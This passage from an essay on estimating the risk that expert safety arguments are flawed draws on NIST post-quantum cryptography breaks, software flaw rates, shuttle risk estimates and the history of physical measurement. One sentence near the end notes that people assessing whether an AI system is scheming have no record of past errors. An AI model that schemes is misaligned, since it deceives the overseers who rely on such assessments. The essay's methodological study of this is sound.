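| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk if the argument fails may be very small. But the failed argument can't be used to estimate that risk, so the estimate has to come from other evidence or a guess, as with any catch-all hypothesis. Ord and colleagues conclude that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates, though they could still have been tiny.

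A second argument for safety helps less if it shares flaws with the first. Suppose either of two arguments is enough to establish the one-in-a-billion figure, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The overall risk falls to about one in 500 million if their flaws are independent, but only to one in ten million if they share a tenth of their flaws.

Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, NASA had officially predicted one failure in 100,000 shuttle launches, according to Fast Company (2024). The shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost a shuttle on two of them. If the official figure had been right, the chance of losing even one would have been about 1 in 740. NASA already had strong evidence against the figure, so this was not a shared blind spot.

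### Cryptographic designs that passed expert review

Past failures are an obvious place to look for an estimate of the formula's probability that the argument is flawed. Cryptography has an unusually clear record of them. In 2017, the US standards agency NIST published 69 designs for encryption and digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and experts then tried to break them. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) records what had happened to each design by December 2023.

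He counts a design as broken if published attacks make its smallest version easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. If it is unclear how much computing an attack needs, he counts the design as unbroken. His lists include 21 designs broken in the first round of review and 12 broken later.

| Designs | Number | Broken by December 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
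| Survived the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Survived, and NIST chose them for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Survived, but NIST did not choose them | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The 36% is a starting point for estimating how often designs that have passed serious expert review fail. It covers almost five years after NIST made its choice in January 2019. The figure is rough because the ten failures came from only six lines of attack, with one paper's attacks accounting for four failures and another's for two more.

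Surprisingly, the designs that NIST chose were broken more often than those it passed over. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and more often after allowing for designs that were broken together. But cryptographers have less reason to attack a design that NIST has passed over, so some of the 18 unbroken designs it passed over may be just as weak.

In a newer competition, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named nine signature designs that had advanced after 18 months of evaluation. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic published an attack on one of them, HAWK. The attack halves HAWK's key strength, which would count as a break under Bernstein's definition because HAWK aims only to match AES-128. One failure in nine is 11%, but eleven weeks is too short to compare that rate with the earlier 36%.

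Bernstein points out that any process that rejects known failures will look perfect on the day it makes its selection. NIST advanced a design called SIKE to a fourth round in 2022, a few weeks before researchers published attacks that broke it. One attack took about ten minutes on a single processor core. Anyone tallying results on the day of the announcement would have counted SIKE as a success.

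### Errors that never enter the record

The time it took to find past errors can help correct for this delay. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, Bernstein (2026) forecasts the number of security flaws in new cryptographic software from the record of past ones. Attackers could have exploited the 201 flaws he studied in three widely used libraries for an average of 5.13 years each. OpenSSL, the largest of the three, had 1.187 reported flaws per thousand lines of added code, and NSS, another of the three, had 0.450. At those rates, 5,000 new lines would bring between two and six flaws.

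The average lifetime also gives an estimate of how many flaws are present now, even if nobody knows what they are. If programmers add flaws at a steady rate, the number present at any time is the yearly rate multiplied by the average lifetime. Ten new flaws a year would mean about 51 not yet found and fixed.

An estimate based on the count of discovered flaws and their average lifetime leaves out flaws that nobody will ever find. If people ever discover only a share *s* of errors, an observed error rate *r* corresponds to a true rate of *r*/*s*. The observed 25% failure rate among designs that survived the first round would mean a true rate of 50% if experts have found only half of the weaknesses. Bernstein warns that actual failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

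Past failures are usually better evidence for the minimum rate of expert error than for the maximum. Even the minimum can be wrong, because someone has to decide what counts as an error. In 1941, anyone scoring physicists' past estimates would have counted Birge's accurate 1929 value for the speed of light as a failure, because it differed from his new, mistaken value by five times the stated error.

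Selection can exaggerate the error rate too. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that journals might favour surprising results, which would make the stated margins of error look too small even if every researcher calculated them correctly. The economist Robin Hanson replied that nearly all studies in this kind of physics get published.

### Which past cases to compare

A base rate also depends on which cases count as comparable. In Bailey's survey, results differed by more than five times their combined error in 12% of comparisons between laboratories, but in only 0.7% of comparisons for stable particles. Hanson, a physicist at Los Alamos, examined 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles and found that they varied only somewhat more than their stated errors implied. A reader assessing a new measurement could get very different estimates of its reliability depending on which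 of these records they used, and each choice would seem reasonable.

A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer examples. Bernstein left out the later rounds of NIST's first competition partly for this reason. He also says that public-key designs based on non-commutative algebra, in which *a* × *b* can differ from *b* × *a*, have a terrible track record. He asks how much that phrase has already biased anyone judging the next such design. Predicting failure from such a record could protect users from a weak design or deprive them of a sound one.

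People can usually find a reason why their own case is different, and sometimes the reason is good. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the attack exploits a specific choice in HAWK's design, and that Falcon, a closely related scheme, is immune. HAWK's failure is therefore little direct evidence against Falcon.

Formal verification is a weaker assurance against the usual flaws than developers might expect. In 2026 a researcher announced two vulnerabilities in a cryptographic library that its makers had described as formally verified. Neither would let an attacker forge a signature on a message of their choosing, so the verified software may still be safer than most.

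Some fields have no usable record. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that weather forecasters judge probabilities well because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results. Researchers assessing whether a new AI system is scheming, the task that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, have no comparable series of past assessments with known outcomes. They could borrow an error rate from physics or cryptography, but choosing between them would be another judgement that nobody could check.

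### The objection to adding a margin for the unknown

A margin for unknown errors can hide conflicts between measurements, as researchers who work on physical constants recognised. Some specialists also object that such a margin is arbitrary. Grégis presents contrasting views on whether stated uncertainties should favour safety or precision.

Perry Metzger made a related objection in the discussion at Overcoming Bias. Laboratories use different instruments and make different mistakes, so a uniform increase would penalise those that had judged their errors correctly. He preferred that researchers publish their data and assumptions so that others could judge the errors. Hanson answered that physicists can correct for overconfidence once they can see a record of it.

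The charge of arbitrariness applies more to some margins than to others. Shlyakhter's factor of 3.8 comes from past measurements, whereas the one in a thousand chance of a flawed argument in the example above is an assumption. Shlyakhter shares the worry that a standard factor ignores the details of a particular study. He recommends calculating the error in the usual way and stating the factor separately, so that anyone can remove it. Physicists looking for conflicts could then use the narrow interval, and somebody deciding whether to launch a crewed spacecraft could use the wide one.

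Beauchemin and Staley argue that investigating uncertainty is valuable even when it doesn't produce a number. Hippolyte Fizeau gave no error estimate when he measured the speed of light in 1849 by shining a beam through the gaps in a spinning toothed wheel. But he took 28 measurements and checked that the results stayed consistent when he changed the aperture, the distance to the mirror and the speed of the wheel. Later users of his result could see which conditions he had tested. Researchers in a field without a record of past errors can still report which conditions they have tested.

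Even a careful study of possible sources of error does not put an upper limit on the total error. Alfred Cornu repeated Fizeau's experiment in the 1870s and devoted at least 75 pages to possible sources of error. He argued that each was small enough to be consistent with his target precision of 0.1%, and reported 300,400 ± 300 kilometres per second. That was about 600 too high, twice his stated error. Several errors just below his limit could together have exceeded it, and he could not have examined a source of error he had not thought of.
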